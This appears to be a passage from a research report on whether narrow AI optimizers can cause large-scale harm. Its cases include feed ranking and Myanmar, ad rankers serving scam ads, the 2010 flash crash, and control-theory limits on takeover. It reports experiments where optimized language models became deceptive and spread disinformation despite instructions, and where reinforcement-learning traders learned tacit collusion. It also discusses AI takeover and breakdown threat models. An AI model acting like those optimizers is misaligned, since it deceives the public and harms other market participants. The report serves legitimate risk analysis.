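Effects of about a tenth of a standard deviation are trivial for any one person, but they can make extreme views much more common across a population. Suppose a billion people's views on some question follow a bell curve, and a ranker moves everyone 0.1 standard deviations towards the hostile end. The number of people more than three standard deviations from the original average on that side would rise from about 1.35 million to 1.87 million, an increase of 38%. The number beyond four standard deviations would rise by about 52%, from 32,000 to 48,000.

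Every step in this illustration could be wrong. Opinions may not follow a bell curve that far from the middle, and a ranker may not move everyone equally. People with extreme views may already see only content that matches them, leaving the ranker no way to move them further, or they may be the easiest to move. The experiments can't settle this. Among Gauthier's 1,206 users, we would expect only one or two beyond three standard deviations, with or without the ranker. Giving an extreme answer on a survey is also very different from committing violence.

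Some evidence connects online hostility to offline violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts surged on German Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the site. They also found that local internet and Facebook outages removed this extra rise. These findings concern the platform as a whole, including its pages, comments and messages, and don't isolate the effect of ranking.

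### Myanmar

Myanmar is the most serious case that anyone has partly blamed on a ranking algorithm. In August 2017, after attacks by an armed group, Myanmar's army began killing Rohingya civilians and burning their villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council estimated that at least 10,000 people had died and called for senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

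The mission placed responsibility mainly on people. Soldiers did the killing under a command that had planned for it, and officials, nationalist politicians and Buddhist monks had spent years describing the Rohingya as a threat. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in Myanmar, where Facebook was the internet for most users, and said the company had been slow and ineffective in responding. But it did not determine how far the posts had led to violence. It asked for an independent examination of that question and regretted that Facebook couldn't supply figures for Myanmar.

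Myanmar's army used Facebook deliberately. Paul Mozur reported in *The New York Times* in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run pages that posed as fan sites for pop stars and national heroes and filled them with false stories about the Rohingya. That August, Facebook removed a network of pages and accounts with about 12 million followers. Under this report's rule, the people who ran the campaign caused its effects, and a purely chronological Facebook feed would have carried it too.

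Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* goes much further in blaming the ranking itself. Amnesty argues that Meta's algorithms actively amplified incitement against the Rohingya because it drew engagement, and that the company therefore contributed substantially to the atrocities and owes the victims compensation. The report relies on interviews with Rohingya refugees and on internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, made public. In a 2019 document, Facebook staff wrote that recommendations and optimizing for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform. According to a 2020 document, more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk known for preaching against Muslims, had come from the feature that suggests what to watch next.

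That last figure is the most direct evidence, because the ranker selected the video for those viewers. But it dates from three years after the massacres, and most of the other documents describe Facebook in general. Nobody has published data showing how much Myanmar's feeds in 2016 and 2017 differed from what people would have seen without ranking. The history is also evidence against the ranker being necessary for such violence. The army drove out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, and mobs attacked Rohingya neighbourhoods in 2012, when very few people in the country were online.

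A second proxy, advertising revenue, may have done as much harm as the feed. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that in 2015, six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news organizations. Facebook then began paying publishers there a share of advertising revenue for articles read inside the app. A year later, legitimate publishers held two of the top ten places, and by 2018 they held none. People had found that invented stories got as many clicks as reported ones and cost less to produce. This happened without any machine planning it, because the ranker only had to keep rewarding what got clicks.

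The most defensible reading is that ranking made hatred more visible and more profitable in a country where an army intended mass murder, and that we can't say how many people would have lived without it. The mass killing in Myanmar was not a world-scale failure by this report's definition, although it was among the worst crimes of the century so far. It matters for the wider question because the same product ran in more than a hundred countries, and much of the difference between them was how bad things could get. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had two people reviewing posts who could read Burmese. Where courts, newspapers and moderators worked, they put up some resistance to the added hostility and limited how bad things could get, a limit the formal models call a floor.

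### How platforms have changed their proxies

The companies have seen some of this harm and changed what their rankers count, as people who doubt that narrow AI could cause a catastrophe would predict. YouTube used to recommend whatever people were likely to click on, so uploaders competed with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, who ran the recommendation system, later wrote that views immediately fell 20% and that the company accepted the loss.

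Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people will watch a long conspiracy film to the end. YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos, counted only the time spent on those with four or five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings that people didn't give. Even so, in January 2019, seven years after adopting watch time, it had to announce a separate, handwritten rule to stop recommending what it called "borderline" content, such as fake miracle cures. By December it reported a 70% drop in American viewing of such videos through recommendations from channels people didn't subscribe to.

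It is uncertain how much harm there was to repair. Milli and colleagues note that later studies found viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from elsewhere. For these viewers, the recommendations mostly matched tastes they already had. Before these studies, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers toward extremism.

Facebook's 2018 change went worse. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The new score gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a long comment up to thirty. Arguments produce long comments, so posts that started them scored highly. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from Haugen's documents, that Facebook's own researchers had found the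 feed becoming angrier, and that political parties in Europe had complained that they had to post negative content to be seen. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook had changed its proxy at least partly for users' wellbeing, but the change damaged something the new score left out.

Facebook's response offers evidence for both sides of the argument about repair. Staff proposed fixes, and according to an internal memo Zuckerberg resisted applying one of them widely if it meant a material loss of interactions. The company did adopt it for political and health posts. In September 2020 it also cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero. *The Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were no less active. If that is right, competition hadn't forced the company to reward anger,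 and the company took three years to learn that doing so gained it no extra activity.

Milli and colleagues report a similar lesson from a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranker can help keep users. They also rebuilt people's timelines from the tweets those people said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but people may also have seen more of what they already agreed with. Platforms can also undo such repairs. Meta reduced political content in its feeds from 2021, then announced in January 2025 that it would bring it back.

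### When the system also writes the message

Ad rankers optimize a proxy that is tied more directly to money than to politics. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025, from internal documents, that Meta had estimated its platforms were showing users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. The company had projected that about $16 billion, a tenth of its 2024 revenue, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher rates to those it suspected with less certainty. People who clicked on one scam ad were likely to see more, because the system treated the click as a sign of interest. Meta called the revenue figure rough and overly inclusive.

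In this case, a ranker working as its owner intended found victims for criminals in many countries for years. The criminals wrote the ads and took the money, so most of the blame is theirs, but the ranker picked out the people most likely to fall for them. The victims are scattered individuals, and their losses rarely weaken a whole institution. Meta could also reduce those losses quickly by refusing advertisers it already suspects.

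Until recently, people wrote the ads and the system could only choose among them. Meta's tools already generate ads as well as place them, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that the company aimed to automate the whole process by the end of 2026. A business would supply a picture of its product and a budget, and the system would produce the words and images, choose the audience and keep whichever versions sold best. The system would still only show people ads, but it would search a space of possible messages with no obvious end, and could write a different one for each person.

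Batu El and James Zou of Stanford tried a small version of this in a 2025 paper, *Moloch's Bargain*. They had language models write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts, and had other language models, playing members of the public, choose between competing versions. They then trained the writing models on the winning versions. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. In the campaign speeches, votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stick to the facts.

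An increase of 188.6% is nearly a tripling, but something rare may still be rare after it triples. The audience was also software, whereas real customers can return a product and remember who sold it. The result is strongest as evidence about the training process, because optimizing for the proxy produced lies that nobody asked for.

Experiments with people support the same conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and his co-authors had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political questions with 19 AI models. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the most persuasive methods also made the claims less accurate. Ngo had expected narrow AI to excel at stirring emotions, but in these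 conversations, giving people a lot of apparent information worked better.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and different co-authors followed this with a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is harder to dismiss than a changed answer on a questionnaire.

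In these conversations, people who had agreed to take part gave the system several minutes of attention. Most people give an ad a second or two, and rival advertisers try to persuade them of different things. These differences will probably shrink, because Meta already offers businesses an AI agent that answers customers in chat, and people can open a chat by tapping an ad. So far nobody has published an experiment in which a system writes the ad, holds the conversation that follows and learns from the sale.

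## Can placing orders harm more than a market?

Exchanges record every order they receive, so investigators can reconstruct a market failure in far more detail than anyone can reconstruct a feed's effects on its readers. The best-documented failure is the American flash crash of May 6, 2010, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated together. Their staffs' report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, traces the start of the crash to an execution algorithm that did nothing except sell one product.

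### Twenty minutes in May 2010

The product was the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. People use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves if it falls. One contract was worth roughly $55,000 that day.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones average of leading shares had fallen about 2.5%. Buyers had also been withdrawing, and the total value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that day to $2.65 billion by the afternoon.

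At 2:32, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Barclays Capital had supplied the widely used algorithm, and Waddell & Reed chose the settings, according to a *New York Times* account reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The company had made one sale at least this large in the previous twelve months, using manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes for the whole order on May 6.

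High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these. Trading volume rose, and the sell algorithm responded by selling faster. The price of the E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

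The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. Waiting buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Many individual shares kept falling because firms that normally stand ready to buy had paused their systems to check whether the prices were real. For some orders to sell at any price, the only bids available were placeholders. The consulting company Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49, and $39.51 by 2:50.

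Most shares were back near their earlier prices by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The main indices closed about 3% down, which would have looked like an ordinary bad day to someone who compared only the opening and closing prices.

### Why volume was a bad measure of what the market could absorb

The 9% rule is of the type BIS described, which trades a steady share of volume. Its purpose was to sell no faster than buyers could absorb. Nobody can measure that directly, so the rule used volume as a proxy. Volume is a fair proxy on a calm day, because many of the trades involve a buyer who wants to keep what they buy.

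If a fund sells a contract to a pension manager who keeps it, volume rises by one and the market has absorbed one contract. If the fund sells it to a trading firm that sells it to another, which sells it to a third, volume rises by three and no one has yet bought the contract to keep. The algorithm counted every trade toward volume, whether or not the buyer kept the contract. Like a time-slicing rule, it wasn't strictly an optimizer. But a learning system trained to keep its sales at 9% of volume would have had the same weakness, and would probably have hit the target more exactly.

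CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the regulators blaming the order. It said the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm ran. The second figure is a weak defence because the algorithm's target was 9% of volume, so its share would have stayed below 9% however badly the market was doing.

CME's figures do show how far the proxy, trading volume, had moved. If 75,000 contracts were less than 9% of the volume, the market traded more than 830,000 contracts in those 20 minutes, or over 41,000 a minute. The average over the regular trading day was at most about 14,000 a minute. So volume was about three times normal when the orders waiting to buy had almost disappeared. Another common gauge, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, also looked healthy. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman,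 said in Senate testimony that it stayed at its minimum for most of that hour.

The following simplified illustration shows how the algorithm could feed on its own sales. Suppose the market trades B contracts a minute without the algorithm, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within the minute. Then

volume this minute = B + m × 0.09 × (volume last minute).

If volume settles, it is the same in both minutes, and solving for it gives

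settled volume = B / (1 − 0.09m).

The table uses a base volume of 14,000 contracts a minute and an order of 75,000.

| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Settled volume, as a multiple of the base | Minutes needed to sell 75,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 55 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 34 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 12 | No limit | 10 |

Each contract sold leads the algorithm to sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute. When m exceeds 11.1, 0.09m is more than one, so the selling grows until something stops it. The algorithm has the same single action and follows the same rule in every row, and only what other traders do with the contracts differs.

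The row for m = 8 happens to match the 20 minutes that the real order took, but this isn't an estimate of m, because volume rose that afternoon for many reasons and m would have changed from minute to minute. The table also shows that the order's size limits the damage, since feedback can't make the algorithm sell more than its 75,000 contracts. At m = 10, the order would run out after 13 minutes, when volume had reached about seven and a half times the base, before it could reach ten times.

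### What caused the crash

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on May 6 and the three days before. They identified as high-frequency traders the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, too few to absorb an order of 75,000. When prices fell on May 6, the relationship between their trading and price changes stayed the same as before. An earlier version of the study concluded that they didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Their contribution is more worrying than a malfunction would be, because it means that systems behaving as they did on ordinary days could take part in a crash.

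In 2015 the American government also blamed Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and kept moving them so that almost none went through. Traders call this spoofing, because the orders give a false impression that many people want to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's orders on May 6 were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20–29% of all orders waiting to sell E-minis. The program changed them over 81,000 times. He cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

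Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market, but this doesn't establish that the 2010 flash crash would not have happened without him. He also pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, and admitted that they made him at least $12.8 million over several years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge gave him a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats.

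Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, thought it "highly unlikely" that he caused it. They used data on every order in the E-mini market, not just completed trades, to test whether large orders placed far from the current price affect later prices, and found almost no effect on the days they studied. They found that Waddell & Reed's sale, in a nervous market, was enough to explain the fall. They acknowledged that some algorithms might have been using those distant orders as a signal, which nobody outside the firms can check.

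Aldrich and colleagues also doubted that the five-second pause alone explains the recovery. That afternoon, public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were increasingly delayed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began marking these trades as late, and prices recovered right after. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current, though the researchers call this idea preliminary.

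The fall may have been deeper because the links between markets broke down. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, argue that traders who normally keep prices the same on different exchanges stopped doing so, and the large seller then had to rely on the buyers in one market. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, the shares whose prices first stopped matching across exchanges were also the first to crash.

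The speed of the sale probably mattered too. The order was small beside the American stock market, and Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) try to explain why seemingly small amounts of selling come before such large falls. The crash of 1929 was somewhat milder than they predicted, and they suggest slower selling as one reason.

An ordinary sale can therefore pass this report's test for a cause, since the fall would probably have stayed small without it. But the nervous market was also necessary. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes after it, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The same rule did great harm when buyers were leaving and little when they were returning. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". If Sarao's orders had been necessary, we could learn less from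 the case about narrow optimizers, because he was deliberately misleading other traders.

### Other automatic sellers: 1987, 2012 and 2025

In the 1980s, many pension funds bought a service called portfolio insurance, which aimed to keep the value of their shares above a chosen minimum. Managers sold stock-index futures when share prices fell and sold more if prices fell further, unlike the 2010 algorithm, which ignored the price. On October 19, 1987, the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and nearly $2 billion of shares, according to the presidential task force that investigated. The Dow fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. The next morning, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, announced that it would supply money to the financial system. It also encouraged banks to keep lending to trading firms, and companies began buying back their own shares. The market took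 about two years to regain its earlier level, but the American economy kept growing until 1990.

On August 1, 2012, a software fault caused Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, to lose more than $460 million. Knight had updated only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, new instructions triggered an old program that split customers' orders into smaller ones but could no longer track how much of each order it had filled, so it kept trading. The SEC later found that 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff initially made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven working servers. Knight needed a $400 million rescue within days. Its trading moved some share prices that morning, but the firm bore almost all of the loss, so it had a strong incentive to stop the trading.

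Cryptocurrency exchanges use a rule much like portfolio insurance, but it protects the exchange. Many of their customers trade with borrowed money. When a customer's collateral gets too small, software closes the position, usually by selling whatever the customer had bought. The sale lowers the price and pushes other customers below their limits. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices began to fall. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of positions that exchanges closed within about a day, which is the size of the positions, not the amount people lost. Bitcoin dropped by more than 10%, and many smaller coins fell much further. Some exchanges ran short of buyers and closed part of the positions of customers who were making money, to balance the books. The selling eased once the most indebted positions were closed,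 and buyers returned to the main coins within hours.

None of these rules included an instruction to stop if it was causing harm. An exchange's pause, a central bank, an engineer and a shortage of remaining debt stopped them from outside. These cases support the skeptics' claim that people stop harmful uses, at least when the failures are fast and visible. But the claim would be weaker if the failures had spread faster than people or institutions could respond.

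### How a market fall reaches the wider economy

A fall in share prices doesn't by itself close factories. American shares lost roughly $5 trillion in value between 2000 and 2002, when the internet boom ended, but the recession was mild. Losses on American home loans a few years later were much smaller, probably hundreds of billions of dollars at first, but they led to the worst worldwide recession since the 1930s. The two cases differed mainly in who owned the assets and how they had paid for them.

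Suppose a fund owns $100 of bonds, bought with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money. If the bonds fall by 5%, they are worth $95, the debt is still $90, and the fund's own stake has halved to $5. To get back to owing nine times its stake, the fund has to shrink its holdings to $50. That means selling $45 of bonds, almost half of what it owns, while an investor who hadn't borrowed could wait. The fund's sales also lower the price for every other fund in the same position.

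How debt is funded matters as well as its size. Before 2008, banks and investment firms funded long-term loans with money they had to borrow again every few days or even every night. When lenders refused to renew, these firms had to sell assets quickly or fail, and they cut their lending to everyone else. The crisis therefore reached people who had never owned a mortgage bond but relied on banks.

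Losses have to last long enough for any of this to happen. The flash crash was mostly over in less than half an hour, so few lenders could react to it, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. In 1987 the losses lasted, and the Federal Reserve had to keep credit available. That was the only one of the four episodes that needed a central bank. Knight's owners had enough capital to absorb most of the damage before new investors arrived. The crypto market carried a lot of debt in 2025, but ordinary banks had lent relatively little against crypto.

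The closest recent call was in Britain in September 2022, when a government budget caused a sharp fall in the price of government bonds. Pension funds had used borrowed money to hold these bonds through specialist funds. As prices fell, the specialist funds had to raise cash, partly by selling bonds, which pushed prices down further. Managers told the Bank of England that several of the funds were about to owe more than they owned. The Bank offered to buy bonds for a limited period and spent about £19 billion, which stopped the cycle. This market sets the government's borrowing costs and affects mortgage rates, so a longer failure would have reached millions of households. People ran these funds, but following their rule of selling when collateral ran short took no more intelligence than the software at a crypto exchange has.

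A narrow trading system is therefore most dangerous where it sells assets that others hold with short-term debt. An execution algorithm trading the shares of a few companies can do little to the wider economy, however badly it behaves. One trading government bonds, or the currency of a country whose companies owe dollars, can take the same actions but affect much more of the economy. In a flash crash in October 2016, sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. A fall of that size that lasted for a year would raise prices across the country. But the known cases of lasting currency collapse involve governments or banks that were already in trouble, and execution algorithms were at most a secondary cause.

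### What changes when the traders learn

People wrote all of the rules above. Systems that learn their own trading rules could behave better, because they might learn that selling when there are few buyers is expensive, but financial authorities worry about what else they might learn.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, published *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. It warned that firms using similar models or data could take similar positions and sell together in bad times. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that it earns more during market stress and then act in ways that make stress more likely, much as a recommender can change its users. The committee gave no example of a trading model doing this.

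The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across the major economies, listed firms trading in similar ways among its main concerns in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and weak control of models. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. According to the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the share of algorithmic trading patent applications with AI content rose from 19% in 2017 to more than half in every year since 2020. The IMF also found that some AI-run investment funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while ordinary actively managed share funds took more than a year. Both figures suggest faster trading, but patents are a poor guide to what firms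 use, and a fund that trades often doesn't necessarily trade like other funds.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, 2025) reports a Federal Reserve experiment in which language models herded less than people. The models played a laboratory game that economists had previously run with people. Each player gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier players did, and chooses whether to buy, sell or wait. The models relied more on their own hints than people did, but when told to maximize profit, they could be induced to herd where herding was profitable. The result suggests that panic is less likely, but models could still make similar trades, because those that share training data may interpret their private hints the same way.

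*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the most detailed study of what trading systems might learn about each other. It concerns speculators who have private information about an asset's value. If one of them trades heavily on this information, the price moves and reveals it. The speculators earn most as a group if they all trade cautiously, but each would gain by trading more than the others. In economic theory, this competition normally erodes the extra profit they would earn from shared caution.

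Dou and colleagues first worked out in theory when speculators can collude, then replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs rewarded for trading profit. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, yet they settled on trading cautiously and kept profits above the competitive level. They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation (Yang, 2025).

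The study found that the programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets they learned to punish heavy trading. If the price moved so much that somebody must have traded heavily, they all traded heavily for a while, which lost everyone money and made caution more profitable. In other markets they learned to be cautious by mistake. The result of a heavy trade depends more on luck, and after an unlucky loss a program rated heavy trading as bad and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the loss had been chance. Dou and colleagues call this second route collusion through biased learning.

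Biased learning bears on Ngo's expectation that simple optimizers would mostly cancel each other out. The programs in the simulation were separate and none copied another, but they used the same learning method, so their mistakes added up. The mistakes of identical systems could also add up in fields other than trading.

The columnist Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper's own summary denies any agreement or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and this matters in court, since competition cases mostly depend on finding an agreement. It matters less for the size of the harm, because if other traders lose money and prices carry less information, the lack of a plan does not make those traders any better off.

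This harm is also gradual. Cautious speculators trade less than competitive ones, so their behaviour doesn't cause a crash. It transfers money from other investors and makes prices a worse guide to what companies are worth. Over many years that could lead people to invest in the wrong things, but the study doesn't measure this. There is also no public evidence that live trading systems have learned to collude this way. The nearest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Economists found that in towns with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had apparently adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one had.

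AI might also shorten the time people have to respond. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists who study financial crises, argue that a crisis depends on whether institutions keep lending or rush to withdraw their money, and that AI systems will make this choice much faster than human committees. A run that once took days might take minutes. Central banks stopped the feedback loops of 1987 and 2022, but both times they had at least a night to decide what to do.

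### What halts, price bands and position limits do to the floor

Exchanges can limit how far a price falls without knowing anything about the algorithms that trade on them. The safeguard that paused the E-mini in 2010 is based on the automatic sell orders that a falling price would trigger. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it paused trading when those orders would have moved the price more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders could place, change and cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it does each morning.

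A price band rejects any trade outside a set range, and a halt stops all trading for a time. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the rule that exchanges first tested after May 2010, which stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The exchanges later replaced this rule with bands for individual shares. For most large companies during most of the day, a share can't trade more than 5% above or below its average price over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Under such rules, Accenture could not have traded at one cent on May 6.

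The rules for halting the whole market were too loose in 2010. Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the official finding that none of the market-wide halts came into effect. The first one required the Dow to fall by 10%, and SEC and CFTC (2010) put the largest fall at 9.16%. A slightly larger fall wouldn't have stopped trading either, because the 10% rule didn't apply after 2:30 p.m. Under the thresholds in place since 2013, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

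These rules limit how far prices can fall in a few minutes or a day, but the limits move. The 5% band follows the share's recent average, so a price can keep falling through a series of bands and pauses. The 20% limit starts again from a lower level the next morning. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, trading stopped on four days, and the S&P 500 still lost about a third of its value in five weeks. The fall ended after the Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds on an enormous scale. So a halt mainly limits how fast a market can fall. In the formal models, it shrinks a trading system's reachable set over an hour but leaves its reachable set over a year almost unchanged.

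A trading halt is very useful against a narrow optimizer, because a rule that sells based on volume or price needs a steady supply of new trades, and the halt cuts off that supply. It also gives people time to come back, but this helps only if they want to. If they believe the asset is worth less, or they need cash, the pause only delays their sale.

Badly designed trading halts can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell as the market neared the first limit. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the regulator suspended the rule. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders couldn't work out what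 a fund was worth while some of the shares inside it weren't trading, which discouraged them from buying it.

Position limits cap how much one trader can hold, to stop speculators from cornering a market. They limit a single system's reach, just as the size of Waddell & Reed's order limited the feedback in the table. But regulators usually exempt firms that are hedging, or trading to protect something they already own. CME Group described Waddell & Reed's order as genuine hedging, so position limits would probably not have blocked it. The limits also apply to each owner separately. A hundred funds can each stay within their limits while similar models lead them all to sell on the same afternoon, and no fund's limit restricts the total.

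Halts work because every trade in a product passes through a few exchanges, which can all stop at once. Crypto exchanges have no common halt and never close, and currencies trade through banks and platforms in many countries. None of these rules would stop a trading system that could act outside the market, like the hedge fund that starts a war for profit in one well-known story.

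## When does a small lever have a large and lasting effect?

In May 2010, one sell order executed by an algorithm threw a whole market into disorder, but nobody could have used that algorithm to run the market. Having few actions is a much greater handicap for bringing about a particular arrangement than for breaking one.

### Steering takes more information than breaking

Picture a row of ten lamps, each with a button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The row has 1,024 possible arrangements. To produce one of them on demand, someone has to make ten correct yes-or-no choices, which amounts to ten bits of information. If the lamps are all lit and the aim is only to spoil the pattern, one press of any button will do it. In general, hitting a target takes about

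bits needed = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ acceptable outcomes).

If only one arrangement in 1,024 is acceptable, choosing it takes ten bits. If half are acceptable, choosing one of them takes one bit. At least one lamp is off in 1,023 of the 1,024 arrangements, so a person who wants only that hardly has to choose.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, applied this sort of counting to regulation in the 1950s. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives his law as

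V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

with each quantity in bits. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances that a regulator faces, V(R) is the variety of its possible responses, K is the amount that buffering absorbs without any response, and V(E) is the variety left in the outcome. Suppose an AI system were trying to hold a government in one particular state, and its opponents had 1,024 possible moves, each of which needed a different answer. If the system had only eight answers and there was no buffering, at least 10 − 3 = 7 bits would get through. That means 128 possible outcomes where the system wanted one.

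Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a similar limit on what a controller can do with what it knows:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty about the system's state. "Open" control means acting without looking, "closed" control means acting on observations, and I(X; C) is the number of bits of information the controller has about the state. So each bit the controller gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could blindly. If the lamps start in a random pattern, pressing buttons blindly leaves them just as random. Someone who can see six lamps can light those six, but the other four could still be in any of 16 patterns.

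Chaotic systems are even harder to control because small differences grow. If uncertainty about the system's state doubles at every step, a controller needs one new bit of information per step just to keep that uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd write that a controller without information about the state of such a system "merely acts as a perturbation".

Some actions need no information because they produce the same result from any starting point. A master switch turns off all ten lamps, whichever ones were on. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call such actions many-to-one. Destruction is often many-to-one, since a library fire leaves ash however the books were arranged. But a master switch can only turn the lamps off. By Touchette and Lloyd's definition, a system is perfectly controllable only if, for every end state, some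 available action reliably leads there.

Ashby, Touchette and Lloyd wrote about keeping order, so the claim that disrupting it takes very little is an inference from their results. If that inference is right, people are better protected from takeover than from breakdown when a system has only a small set of actions. Whoever takes over a country has to keep many things within a narrow range while inventive people push back. Ngo's argument that extreme optimization takes general reasoning is persuasive about takeover, but much less reassuring about a system that only has to cause a breakdown.

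Even the protection against takeover comes mainly from limits on what the optimizer can sense and has learned, not from the number of actions it can take. An ad ranker that picks from 16 million ads makes a choice worth about 24 bits each time it fills a slot. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby's 1956 textbook, distinguishes regulators that can't sense enough, like a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen, from those that can't act enough, like a ship with a stuck rudder. The ranker is more like the driver. It has excellent data on clicks but none on events in a ministry or a bank, and nobody has trained it to connect the two.

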